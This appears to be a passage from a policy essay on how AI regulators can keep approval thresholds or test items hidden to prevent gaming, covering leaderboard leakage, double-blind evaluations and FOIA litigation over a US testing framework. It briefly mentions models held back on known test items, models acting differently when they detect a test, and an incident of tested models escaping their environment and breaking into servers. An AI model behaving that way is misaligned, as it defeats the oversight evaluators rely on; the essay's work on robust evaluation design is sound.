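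The regulator can require test logs and records of failures instead of relying on developers' claims, and punish a company that hides them. Even imperfect tests of the regulator's own can help if the company wants a reputation for honesty. Moreno de Barreda cites a 2004 model by Olszewski in which an adviser who wants to seem honest becomes more truthful because the listener cross-checks the advice against its own information. Such checks could work well with a few large developers that apply repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart would also make developers publish and defend their assumptions, have outside experts review the arguments, and stop development if the arguments were inadequate. A regulator could adopt the first two steps without the third, which would halt a lot of work if Barnett and Thiergart are right about current evaluations.

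The regulator should also be careful about when it gives guidance. Suppose the developer knows that ten copies of its model working together can take over fifteen networks, while one copy can take over five. If the regulator has already given a range of "two to six", the developer knows that the result for one copy will pass and has a strong reason not to mention the other. If the regulator asks for all the results first, the developer has to decide what to hand over without knowing which results will matter. The regulator can still name the risk early, so that the developer can design for it, and give a range only after it has the developer's evidence.

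## Can the standard be public while the test stays hidden?

Strategic vagueness hides the threshold. The main alternative is to publish the threshold and hide the test items. China partly does this by publishing pass marks but not officials' own questions. In the network example, the regulator would announce that it refuses any model that takes over eight or more of forty simulated company networks, but would keep the networks secret.

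A developer then couldn't train its model to hold back on those forty alone, but it could still aim for seven. The regulator could announce that it will refuse five or more, so that the developer submits at four. In Matsuno's model that threat isn't credible, because a regulator that receives an AI at seven would rather approve it than refuse it. A law requiring the regulator to apply its published threshold would make the threat credible.

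But a single binding threshold must apply to many models, and the right level may differ between them. Under Matsuno's loss formula, a binding threshold in the middle of the possible standards does better than the best set of vague ranges if those standards span less than twice the regulator's tolerance, and worse if they span more. With a tolerance of three takeovers, the limit is a span of six. In the main example, the standards span eight times the tolerance, and a single threshold would give an average loss of 5.3, compared with 0.25 for the five ranges. A public threshold therefore suits risks whose acceptable level changes little between models.

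### When hiding the items backfires

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams to policing a road. Drivers who know where the police are will slow down there and speed everywhere else. Drivers who don't know will slow down everywhere if they think they are likely enough to be caught, and will otherwise speed everywhere.

The same thing can happen in an AI test. Suppose there are 100 ways to break into a network, and the regulator has the staff to test 20 of them. The developer pays a fine of $10 million for each tested technique that its model can still use.

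| Developer's cost of removing one technique | Techniques removed if the regulator names the 20 | Techniques removed if it keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20 | **100** |
| $3 million | **20** | 0 |

If the list is secret, each technique has a 20% chance of being on it, so leaving a technique in place costs the developer an average of $2 million in fines. That makes a $1 million fix worthwhile, but not a $3 million one. If the regulator could test 40 techniques, the average fine would be $4 million, and both fixes would be worthwhile.

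Lazear concludes that the best rule depends on how hard it is to learn and to monitor. Students who find learning hard should be told exactly what the test requires, while a vaguer standard suits more able students.

For frontier AI, this mostly favours hiding the items, because a developer would lose far more from a refusal than from fixing most individual weaknesses. Jailbreaks may be an exception. No developer can currently prevent all of them, so developers might not try if the list is secret, but naming the few most dangerous ones could at least get those fixed. Under a veto, unlike under fines that add up with each technique, a developer close to passing has a strong reason to fix one more weakness, but one far from passing gains nothing until it has fixed many.

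### Hiding how much each task counts

A regulator could also name everything it tests but hide how heavily each part counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse this using an employer and a worker who has two tasks. Only the worker knows which task is easier for them, and the employer wants a reasonable amount of effort on both. Pay is a weighted sum of the two results. If the weights are public, the worker concentrates too much on the easier task. Even letting the worker choose from a menu of public weights can't ensure effort on both tasks regardless of which one the worker finds easier.

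The employer can do better by announcing two sets of weights, each favouring a different task, and tossing a coin to choose between them after the worker has decided what to do. Suppose an AI developer has ten months to spend on reducing two risks. A month spent on hacking earns it 1.1 points, and a month spent on biological weapons earns it 1 point. If both scores count equally, it spends all ten months on hacking. If a coin toss decides which score counts, that plan earns 11 points or nothing, an average of 5.5. If the developer instead divides its time so that both scores are equal, it earns 5.2 points for certain, which a developer that dislikes risk will prefer.

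The result depends on that dislike of risk. A developer that cares only about its average score would still spend all its time on hacking. Ederer and colleagues prove that some public scheme beats the hidden weights if the worker has no private information, is too comfortable with risk to work on both tasks, or has an employer who doesn't care enough about balance. They also prove that hidden weights, chosen well, beat every public scheme of this type in three cases:

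- the worker's private preference between the tasks is small;
- the worker strongly dislikes risk, and results measure effort accurately;
- spreading effort does little to average out measurement errors, because the errors are small or affect both tasks alike.

Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study every subject if they couldn't tell which ones the exam would cover.

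An AI regulator can often get a developer to balance its effort across risks without choosing the weights at random. If the regulator publishes separate thresholds for hacking and biological weapons, and refuses any model that fails either, the developer has to work on both. Ederer and colleagues consider only weighted sums, partly because more complex schemes are hard to design and explain, but two thresholds are simple enough. Hiding the weights is more useful within a single risk, where there are too many techniques to give each its own threshold.

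### Public prompts, key lengths and nuclear indicators

MLCommons, a non-profit that produces industry benchmarks, combines a public standard with a hidden test. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often chatbots give unacceptable answers in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons publishes the definitions and the grading scale. A chatbot is "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many unacceptable answers as a reference system, and "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers are unacceptable.

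Each language has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 for the official test, which stay confidential. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a developer preparing for the official test can start with 1,200 openly licensed prompts, then use the full practice set with an open-source evaluator (the AI system that marks the answers). The developer can then practise with the private evaluator that marks the official test, but can publish only its official result. A developer who practises with the private evaluator can learn which answers it wrongly accepts.

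The network test would need practice items too, because a developer can't interpret "eight out of forty" without knowing how well the forty networks are defended. Practice networks drawn at random from the same pool would help it judge their difficulty. They would also help the regulator detect gaming, because a difference in difficulty would be unlikely to explain a large gap between practice and official results.

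In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from AI, the researchers released about 30% of their test cases and kept the rest private. They then built two systems to exploit the released cases, one by giving a model the expert answers in its prompt and the other by training a model on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the released cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

Under the US export controls on encryption, the key lengths were also public while the methods of assessment were classified. De Mooy proposes doing the same for AI by publishing the automated hacking abilities that trigger a review and keeping the tests classified. However, a company knows a key length from its own design, but it needs a test to find out how many networks its model can take over. De Mooy's thresholds would also determine which models are reviewed, not which ones are approved.

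A third approach is to tell developers more than the public. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Anthropic's models. It then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which was running on a limited share of conversations by August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

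To test the classifier, Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial prompts based on the agency's examples, and the agency checked that the results matched the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones. In real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news, so the artificial test was probably too easy.

The agency had no veto here, and both sides wanted the classifier to work. But a developer that only wanted approval could build a classifier that caught the listed signs and little else, so a regulator that shared such a list would need to write its own test prompts and keep them hidden.

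### What each verdict gives away

A regulator reveals more about its hidden threshold each time it answers a developer. Suppose Matsuno's regulator announces that the threshold lies in a range 1.6 wide, then gives informal verdicts on drafts. The developer can test the middle of the remaining range each time, and each verdict rules out half of it. Four verdicts narrow the range from 1.6 to 0.1. If the developer then submits at the bottom of the remaining range, the regulator's average loss rises from 0.25 to about 0.90, nearly as much as if it had announced its exact standard.

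This is a good reason to publish the threshold and hide the test items. Items leak too, but the regulator can then replace the forty networks, which it can't do with the level of risk it considers acceptable.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a hidden test's answers can leak through scores alone. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a subject submits forty sets of random answers to a forty-question true-or-false exam and learns the score for each. If they then answer each question the way most of the sets scoring above half did, they should get about 29 right, but on a new exam they would still get about 20. Blum and Hardt ran this attack on a simulated competition with 4,000 hidden answers. The apparent score rose rapidly with the number of submissions, while the score on 8,000 other answers stayed at chance.

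Repeated use of a hidden test can make its scores misleading even if nobody cheats. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who used the same 10,000 hidden records to check which variables looked useful and then to test the finished predictor. The data were random, so no predictor could have a true accuracy above 50%, but the finished one scored over 63% on the hidden records. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that once a team changes its model in response to a score, the model depends on the hidden data, and later scores are no longer a fair estimate of its quality.

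### Limiting the leak

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the same team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin in the network test is three, and a developer's first model takes over 14 networks. If the next version takes over 13, the developer hears "14" again and can't tell whether its change helped. If the version after that takes over 10, the developer hears "10". Small differences are mostly luck, so hiding them loses little useful information. The reported count can fall at most four times from 14, however often the developer submits.

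With k submissions and n test items, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to

(log k / n)^(1/3).

Going from ten submissions to a thousand multiplies the first expression by ten and the second by only about 1.4. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, and the ranking hardly changed, so the Ladder seems to do little harm when teams aren't gaming the score.

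The simplest version assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. An AI regulator could count a company and its subsidiaries as one applicant, but stopping separate companies from comparing results would be harder.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout works well with a practice set. The regulator compares the developer's score on the practice items with its score on the hidden ones. If the two are close, the regulator only confirms the practice score. If they are far apart, it gives the hidden score with a small random error. After giving a fixed number of hidden scores, it stops answering any queries. A developer can ask many times and learn almost nothing about the hidden items, unless it has tuned its model to the practice items, in which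 case it soon reaches the limit.

These guarantees need a large test. Hardt says the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of hidden items. AILuminate's 12,000 prompts might be enough for a useful guarantee, but forty networks are far too few. A regulator with a small, expensive test has to give less feedback and build new items.

Dwork and colleagues also give a reason to withhold the count after a refusal. They show that feedback can multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most the number of possible sequences of answers the developer could have received. If the regulator reports the count after each failure, there are 33 possible answers each time, from 8 to 40, and more than a million possible sequences before a fifth attempt. If it reports only "fail", there is only one possible sequence. The bound is a worst case and the real difference would be much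 smaller, but the count clearly reveals more than the verdict.

A developer can still pass by luck if the regulator says only "fail". A model that averages nine takeovers has an 82% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and new networks would only give it new chances. If the regulator requires the average of all five runs to be below eight takeovers, the chance falls to 18%. This would be unfair to a developer that had improved its model between runs, so the regulator should restart the average when the developer can show what it changed.

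For the network test, these ideas suggest four rules:

| | Rule | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice** | Developers can test as often as they like on practice networks from the same pool | Submissions made only to find out how hard the test is |
| **Feedback** | After a refusal, the regulator describes the type of weakness the model exploited, but not the count or the network | Working out the hidden networks from scores |
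| **Resubmission** | The developer shows what it changed; otherwise the regulator averages the new run with earlier ones | Passing by luck |
| **Replacement** | The regulator retires networks that have leaked or that its feedback has made easy to guess | Training a model to hold back on particular networks |

The feedback rule still reveals something about the test, but a developer that learns its model is good at stealing passwords can respond by preventing the model from stealing them anywhere. The regulator wants this response, and it can build new networks to check that the fix works on them too.

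Replacing test items makes a public threshold harder to interpret. If the new networks have weaker defences, eight takeovers no longer indicate the same danger. MLCommons (2026) plans to replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish well between systems. It plans to track each prompt's difficulty with statistical methods from exams such as the SAT. It also grades chatbots mostly against a reference system, so a harder set of prompts should affect both the chatbot and the reference. An AI regulator could run a reference model on each new set of networks and adjust the threshold by a published formula.

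### Keeping the items secret and correct

Even running a hidden test can reveal it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that if an evaluator sends prompts through a developer's usual online service, the developer can read them. To guard against this, evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and developers' promises not to keep records.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical alternative that Google tried with partners including MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The model and the prompts go into a sealed computing environment, where Google can't see the prompts and the evaluators can't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This is promising, but the pilot used one of Google's lighter models on Google's own cloud service, and the scores can still leak information about the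 test items.

Hiding the items is also less useful if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, as current models sometimes do.

A hidden test is harder to check for mistakes. Suppose a model takes over seven networks, but a fault in an eighth records a takeover that never happened. The regulator refuses the model, and the developer has no way to find the fault. Scoring mistakes are common enough to matter. MLCommons cites an estimate that disagreement between evaluators over particular items accounts for 44–61% of the variance in measurements of AI safety. It also warns that the evaluator in an early version of its jailbreak benchmark has error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", which would include a veto.

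*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing test items and each model's responses wherever law and ethics allow, so that outsiders can examine the results. Publishing the items would also help honest developers remove them from their training data, but a dishonest developer could train on them.

Delaying publication avoids part of this conflict. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an event at which developers commit to a final version of their model before anyone opens the tasks, every model runs under the same conditions, and the organisers release everything afterwards. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes that evaluators publish hashes of the questions and answers in advance and never reuse a question after its release. For the network test, the regulator could publish hashes of the networks in advance, then release retired networks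 once their weaknesses were no longer dangerous. Outsiders could use the hashes to check that the released networks were the originals.

That could take years, which is too late for a developer denied approval because of a faulty network. An independent reviewer with access to the forty networks could check the disputed result within days, without showing the developer the networks.

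## May a regulator lawfully keep its criteria secret?

A secret threshold could make AI models safer and still be unlawful, or unfair to the companies that have to meet it.

In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), a federal appeals court considered how Atlanta awarded liquor store licences. Hornsby said that she met all the requirements, that the city had refused her without giving a reason, and that applicants needed their local aldermen's approval. The court held that if the city had no ascertainable standards that applicants could try to meet, it had to stop refusing licences until it adopted some.

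A developer facing a secret threshold has similar complaints. It doesn't know what to change before it applies, and if it fails, it can't show that the regulator made a mistake. It also can't tell whether a rival passed because its model was safer or because officials preferred the company. These complaints would be just as valid even if secrecy improved safety.

Unequal treatment is already an issue in the US, where some large developers have seen the August framework and much of the industry hasn't. Those developers also agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy fears that companies' political donations could affect how the government treats their models. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) cites reporting that President Trump takes a close personal interest in these donations, but gives no evidence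 that they have affected the treatment of any model. While the criteria are secret, however, the government can't easily show that they haven't.

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) points out that refusals raise the same suspicion. Londoño also argues that secrecy defeats the purpose of a review, which is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. That opinion is of little use if nobody knows who gave it or what they checked.

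### What American law requires

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule binds anyone. The banks that sued the Federal Reserve wanted it to follow this process for its stress tests. Agencies can skip the process for general statements of policy, for military and foreign affairs, and when they have good cause, such as an emergency.

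A secret numerical requirement that applies to everyone is open to challenge under this law. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a man who kept lions and tigers in Indiana had a six-foot fence around his compound. The published rule required only a structurally sound enclosure, but an internal memo told inspectors to require eight feet. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the eight-foot requirement because the department had not taken comments on it and could not derive it from the published rule. A secret threshold of eight takeovers looks vulnerable for the same reasons.

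The regulator has more freedom if it decides the right level separately for each model, because agencies may develop policy through individual decisions. But it must still explain how it got from the evidence to each decision, because courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), sellers of dietary supplements challenged the Food and Drug Administration, which had rejected their health claims for lack of "significant scientific agreement" without saying what would count as agreement. The court told the agency to explain what the phrase meant. The agency could do this case by case, but companies had to be able to work out the principles behind its decisions.

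The Freedom of Information Act also bars what judges call secret law. Besides answering requests for documents, agencies must publish their general rules and policies and make available any staff instructions that affect the public. In 2013 a federal judge criticised the idea of governing by secret law and ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development, which the government had called a privileged communication. However, an agency can apply an unpublished rule to someone who actually knew about it in time. A regulator could therefore enforce a rule it had told developers about privately, so this part of the law protects applicants better than it protects the public.

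These duties may not apply to the power that the US government has used. The 2018 statute behind most export controls exempts decisions made under it from public comment and from the usual review for arbitrariness, so a company in Anthropic's position would have to rely mainly on the Constitution to challenge such a decision. The August framework is officially voluntary, so the government could argue that a review under it produces no decision to challenge. That argument is weaker if the Center for American Progress is right that the framework is voluntary in name only.

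Courts don't always defer to the government on security. In August 2026 a federal judge found that a separate set of measures against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, was "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

### What a regulator can withhold

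The Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions. Exemption 1, for national security, applies if information meets the criteria of the executive order on classification and officials have properly classified it (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2025). The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

Even a decision based on classified evidence can require some disclosure to the company. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a US Navy training site. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. appeals court held that the company had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. Ralls already owned the projects, so the case is a closer precedent for recalling a model than for refusing to approve a new one.

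For about thirty years, courts also let US agencies withhold internal manuals if publication would help people get around the rules. The Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), holding that the exemption those courts had relied on covered only personnel matters. A narrower exemption for law enforcement still lets agencies withhold investigative techniques, as well as investigation guidelines if releasing them could help people circumvent the law.

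The forty simulated networks would probably qualify if a court treated the regulator's testing as law enforcement, which can include civil enforcement. The threshold is a harder case, because a developer that learns it is eight and submits at seven hasn't circumvented anything. The law may protect the test items, which developers could use to fake safety, but not the number that strategic vagueness is meant to hide. Congress could change this by adding an exemption, as it has already done for bank supervisors' reports on the banks they examine.

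### The European duty to give reasons

EU institutions must give reasons for their legal acts. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives people the right to be heard before a decision that harms them and the right to see their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality. The AI Act extends similar protections to developers of general-purpose models. Before ordering a developer to withdraw a model, the Commission would normally have to give the developer at least ten working days to respond. It would also have to state the exact grounds for the order and explain how to challenge it.

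These duties require a regulator to tell a developer why it failed, but not necessarily what would have passed. Two airport security cases show how differently European and American courts can treat rules that people couldn't read in advance.

In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport made a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, leave his plane because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The EU had never published its list of banned articles, and its Court of Justice held in 2009 that an unpublished list could not impose obligations on individuals. In the American case *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), John Gilmore refused to show identification at two California airports, and the government wouldn't let him read the written identification policy. An appeals court read it privately and upheld it, partly because airline staff had told him what it required.

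An EU regulator would therefore have trouble enforcing a general rule that contains a secret threshold, while an American one might be able to if it told each developer the threshold. The AI Act largely avoids the problem by having developers write their own thresholds.

### Protect Democracy's suit

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy asked four US government bodies for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued all four bodies on September 1.

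Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the procedure, the participants and the criteria for deciding who gets access to new models. It expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and the thresholds for coverage. The June order classified only the benchmarking process, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). An unnamed White House official also implied in August that the framework was unclassified, but refused to "broadcast" it to everyone.

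Protect Democracy also makes a safety argument. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. But the people now working on safeguards can't know whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, or whether its requirements conflict with what they are building. This is a good reason to publish which risks the review covers, though it doesn't require publishing a pass mark.

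In mid-September the government released 132 pages. They revealed very little, according to the AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this stage as an agreement between the two sides. On October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny lists the exemptions it claimed:

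| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security (1), a statute requiring secrecy (3), privileged communications (5) |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged communications (5) |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security (1), a statute requiring secrecy (3), confidential business information (4) |

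The claim of privilege over the framework looks weak. The privilege mainly protects advice that officials receive before a decision, but the White House had called the framework complete and shown it to more than ten companies. According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, argues that the agencies carrying out the framework have no executive privilege.

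The secrecy statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share with the government about threats and defences. It does not appear to cover a framework the government wrote itself. The claim of business confidentiality is more plausible, because companies usually keep customer lists private.

The remaining argument for withholding the framework, national security, is probably the government's best, but the August remark complicates it somewhat. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. If the framework was already classified on August 4, the company representatives who reviewed it should have needed security clearances.

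The government's answer on legal authority is also odd, because the only record it identified is a draft dated nine days before the signed order. Either the agencies never wrote down a fuller legal basis, or their search missed it.

As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case that judges review such withholding afresh, read the exemptions narrowly and require the agency to justify it. But a Department of Justice guide cites cases in which courts accepted an agency's sworn explanation because it was reasonably specific and nothing in the record contradicted it or suggested bad faith. The August remark might count as a contradiction. The judge could also read the seven pages privately. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia asked to review documents this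 way in *Center for Public Integrity v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2020) because the government's descriptions of them were too poor to support a ruling.

Even a win could come too late to help with the models now under review. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year. A law that requires publication by a fixed date would work better. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia enforced such a law in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which concerned a requirement that the executive branch publish certain spending decisions within two days.

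### What the critics want

De Mooy asks five questions of any framework: what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. Londoño wants the government to publish its definition of a covered model and its evaluation criteria. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), U.S. senators ask for a public framework based in statute.

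Most of these demands have little to do with the threshold for approval:

| Demand | Would meeting it help developers game the approval? |
|---|---|
| Say which abilities make a model subject to review | Not the approval itself, but it could help a developer avoid review |
| Publish the evaluation criteria | Yes, if they include the threshold or test details; hardly, if they only name the risks |
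| Set a maximum length for reviews | Only if a developer can run down the clock |
| Limit decisions to a fixed list of outcomes, with written reasons | Only if the reasons reveal scores or test items |
| Publish the rules for choosing trusted partners | No |
| Allow an appeal to another authority | No, if that authority keeps the test confidential |
| Publish yearly statistics and prompt notice of restrictions | Very little |

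Under De Mooy's proposed time limit, if the government hasn't decided when time runs out, the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. This would discourage needless delay, but it would also reward a developer that was slow to hand over evidence. An understaffed regulator could also approve dangerous models by default. The regulator should at least be able to pause the time limit while it waits for evidence from the developer.

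The White House has defended its secrecy by citing national security and saying the framework is still evolving, according to The Daily Signal. The security argument is strong for the benchmark, because publishing it could show foreign hackers what the tests miss. But it doesn't justify hiding how long a review takes or where to appeal. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works.

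The pace of AI development is a better argument against formal rulemaking than against publication. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and a test could be obsolete before an agency finished taking comments on it. Barr made a similar complaint about stress tests. But the government could publish a dated version of its procedure and replace it as needed, while keeping the same appeal rights from one version to the next.

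Publishing what a model can do may also cause harm. Suppose the regulator refuses to approve a model because it can break into the control systems of water utilities. Announcing this would tell attackers what to try with similar models they already have. The regulator could give the developer its full reasons but tell the public only that it had refused the model over a cyber risk. It could then publish the details once the utilities had fixed their systems. De Mooy allows narrow national security redactions, and the senators would accept a classified annex to the answers they requested.

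### Can deliberate vagueness survive in court?

Strategic vagueness raises a problem of fair notice that Matsuno's model leaves out. In the network example, suppose the regulator truthfully says that its standard is between two and six takeovers, and the developer submits at six. If the standard is two and the tolerance is three, the regulator refuses. The developer can complain that it chose a number inside the range it was given. The regulator could reply that the range described the level it thought right, not every level it would approve, but a judge might well side with the developer.

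If courts required approval of anything inside an announced range, developers would submit at the top of it. In Matsuno's main example, the regulator's average loss with five ranges would then rise from 0.25 to 0.85, slightly more than it would lose by disclosing nothing.

The regulator can mostly solve this by making each range no wider than its tolerance, so that everything inside the range would pass. In the network example, it could say "two to five", and the developer's best choice would still be five. In the main example, it would need eight ranges instead of five, and its loss would be 0.33. Fair notice would therefore somewhat reduce the regulator's precision in steering developers, but strategic vagueness would keep most of its advantage over silence.

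The duty to give reasons is harder to satisfy. After *Pearson*, a regulator that refused a model at nine takeovers couldn't just say that nine was too many. It could give a principle without a number, explaining that the model broke into networks defended as well as a typical hospital's and that the benefits of release didn't justify the danger. But if the regulator had approved another model at seven, the judge could ask why it treated the two differently. A convincing answer might come close to revealing the threshold, though the judge could hear that part in private.

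A regulator would have a stronger legal position if it set a separate standard for each release, as in Matsuno's model. A single secret number applied to every release would resemble the eight-foot fence rule. But the regulator would have to justify each separate standard and explain why it was more lenient with one company than with another.

The regulator's reasons for tolerating extra risk would matter too. If someone with standing to sue, such as a company that the model had attacked, challenged the approval, a court could accept a wish to avoid delaying useful work as a reason, but probably not a wish to avoid a lawsuit.

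A developer could also request the exact standard under the Freedom of Information Act without waiting for a refusal. Before deciding the case, the regulator could argue that the standard was part of its internal deliberations. That argument would be much weaker after the decision, because the privilege for deliberations doesn't generally protect the law an agency applies. The regulator might then have to disclose the standard for one model while developers were preparing the next. This would do little harm if standards varied widely between models, but if they stayed the same, it would reveal much of what the next model had to meet.
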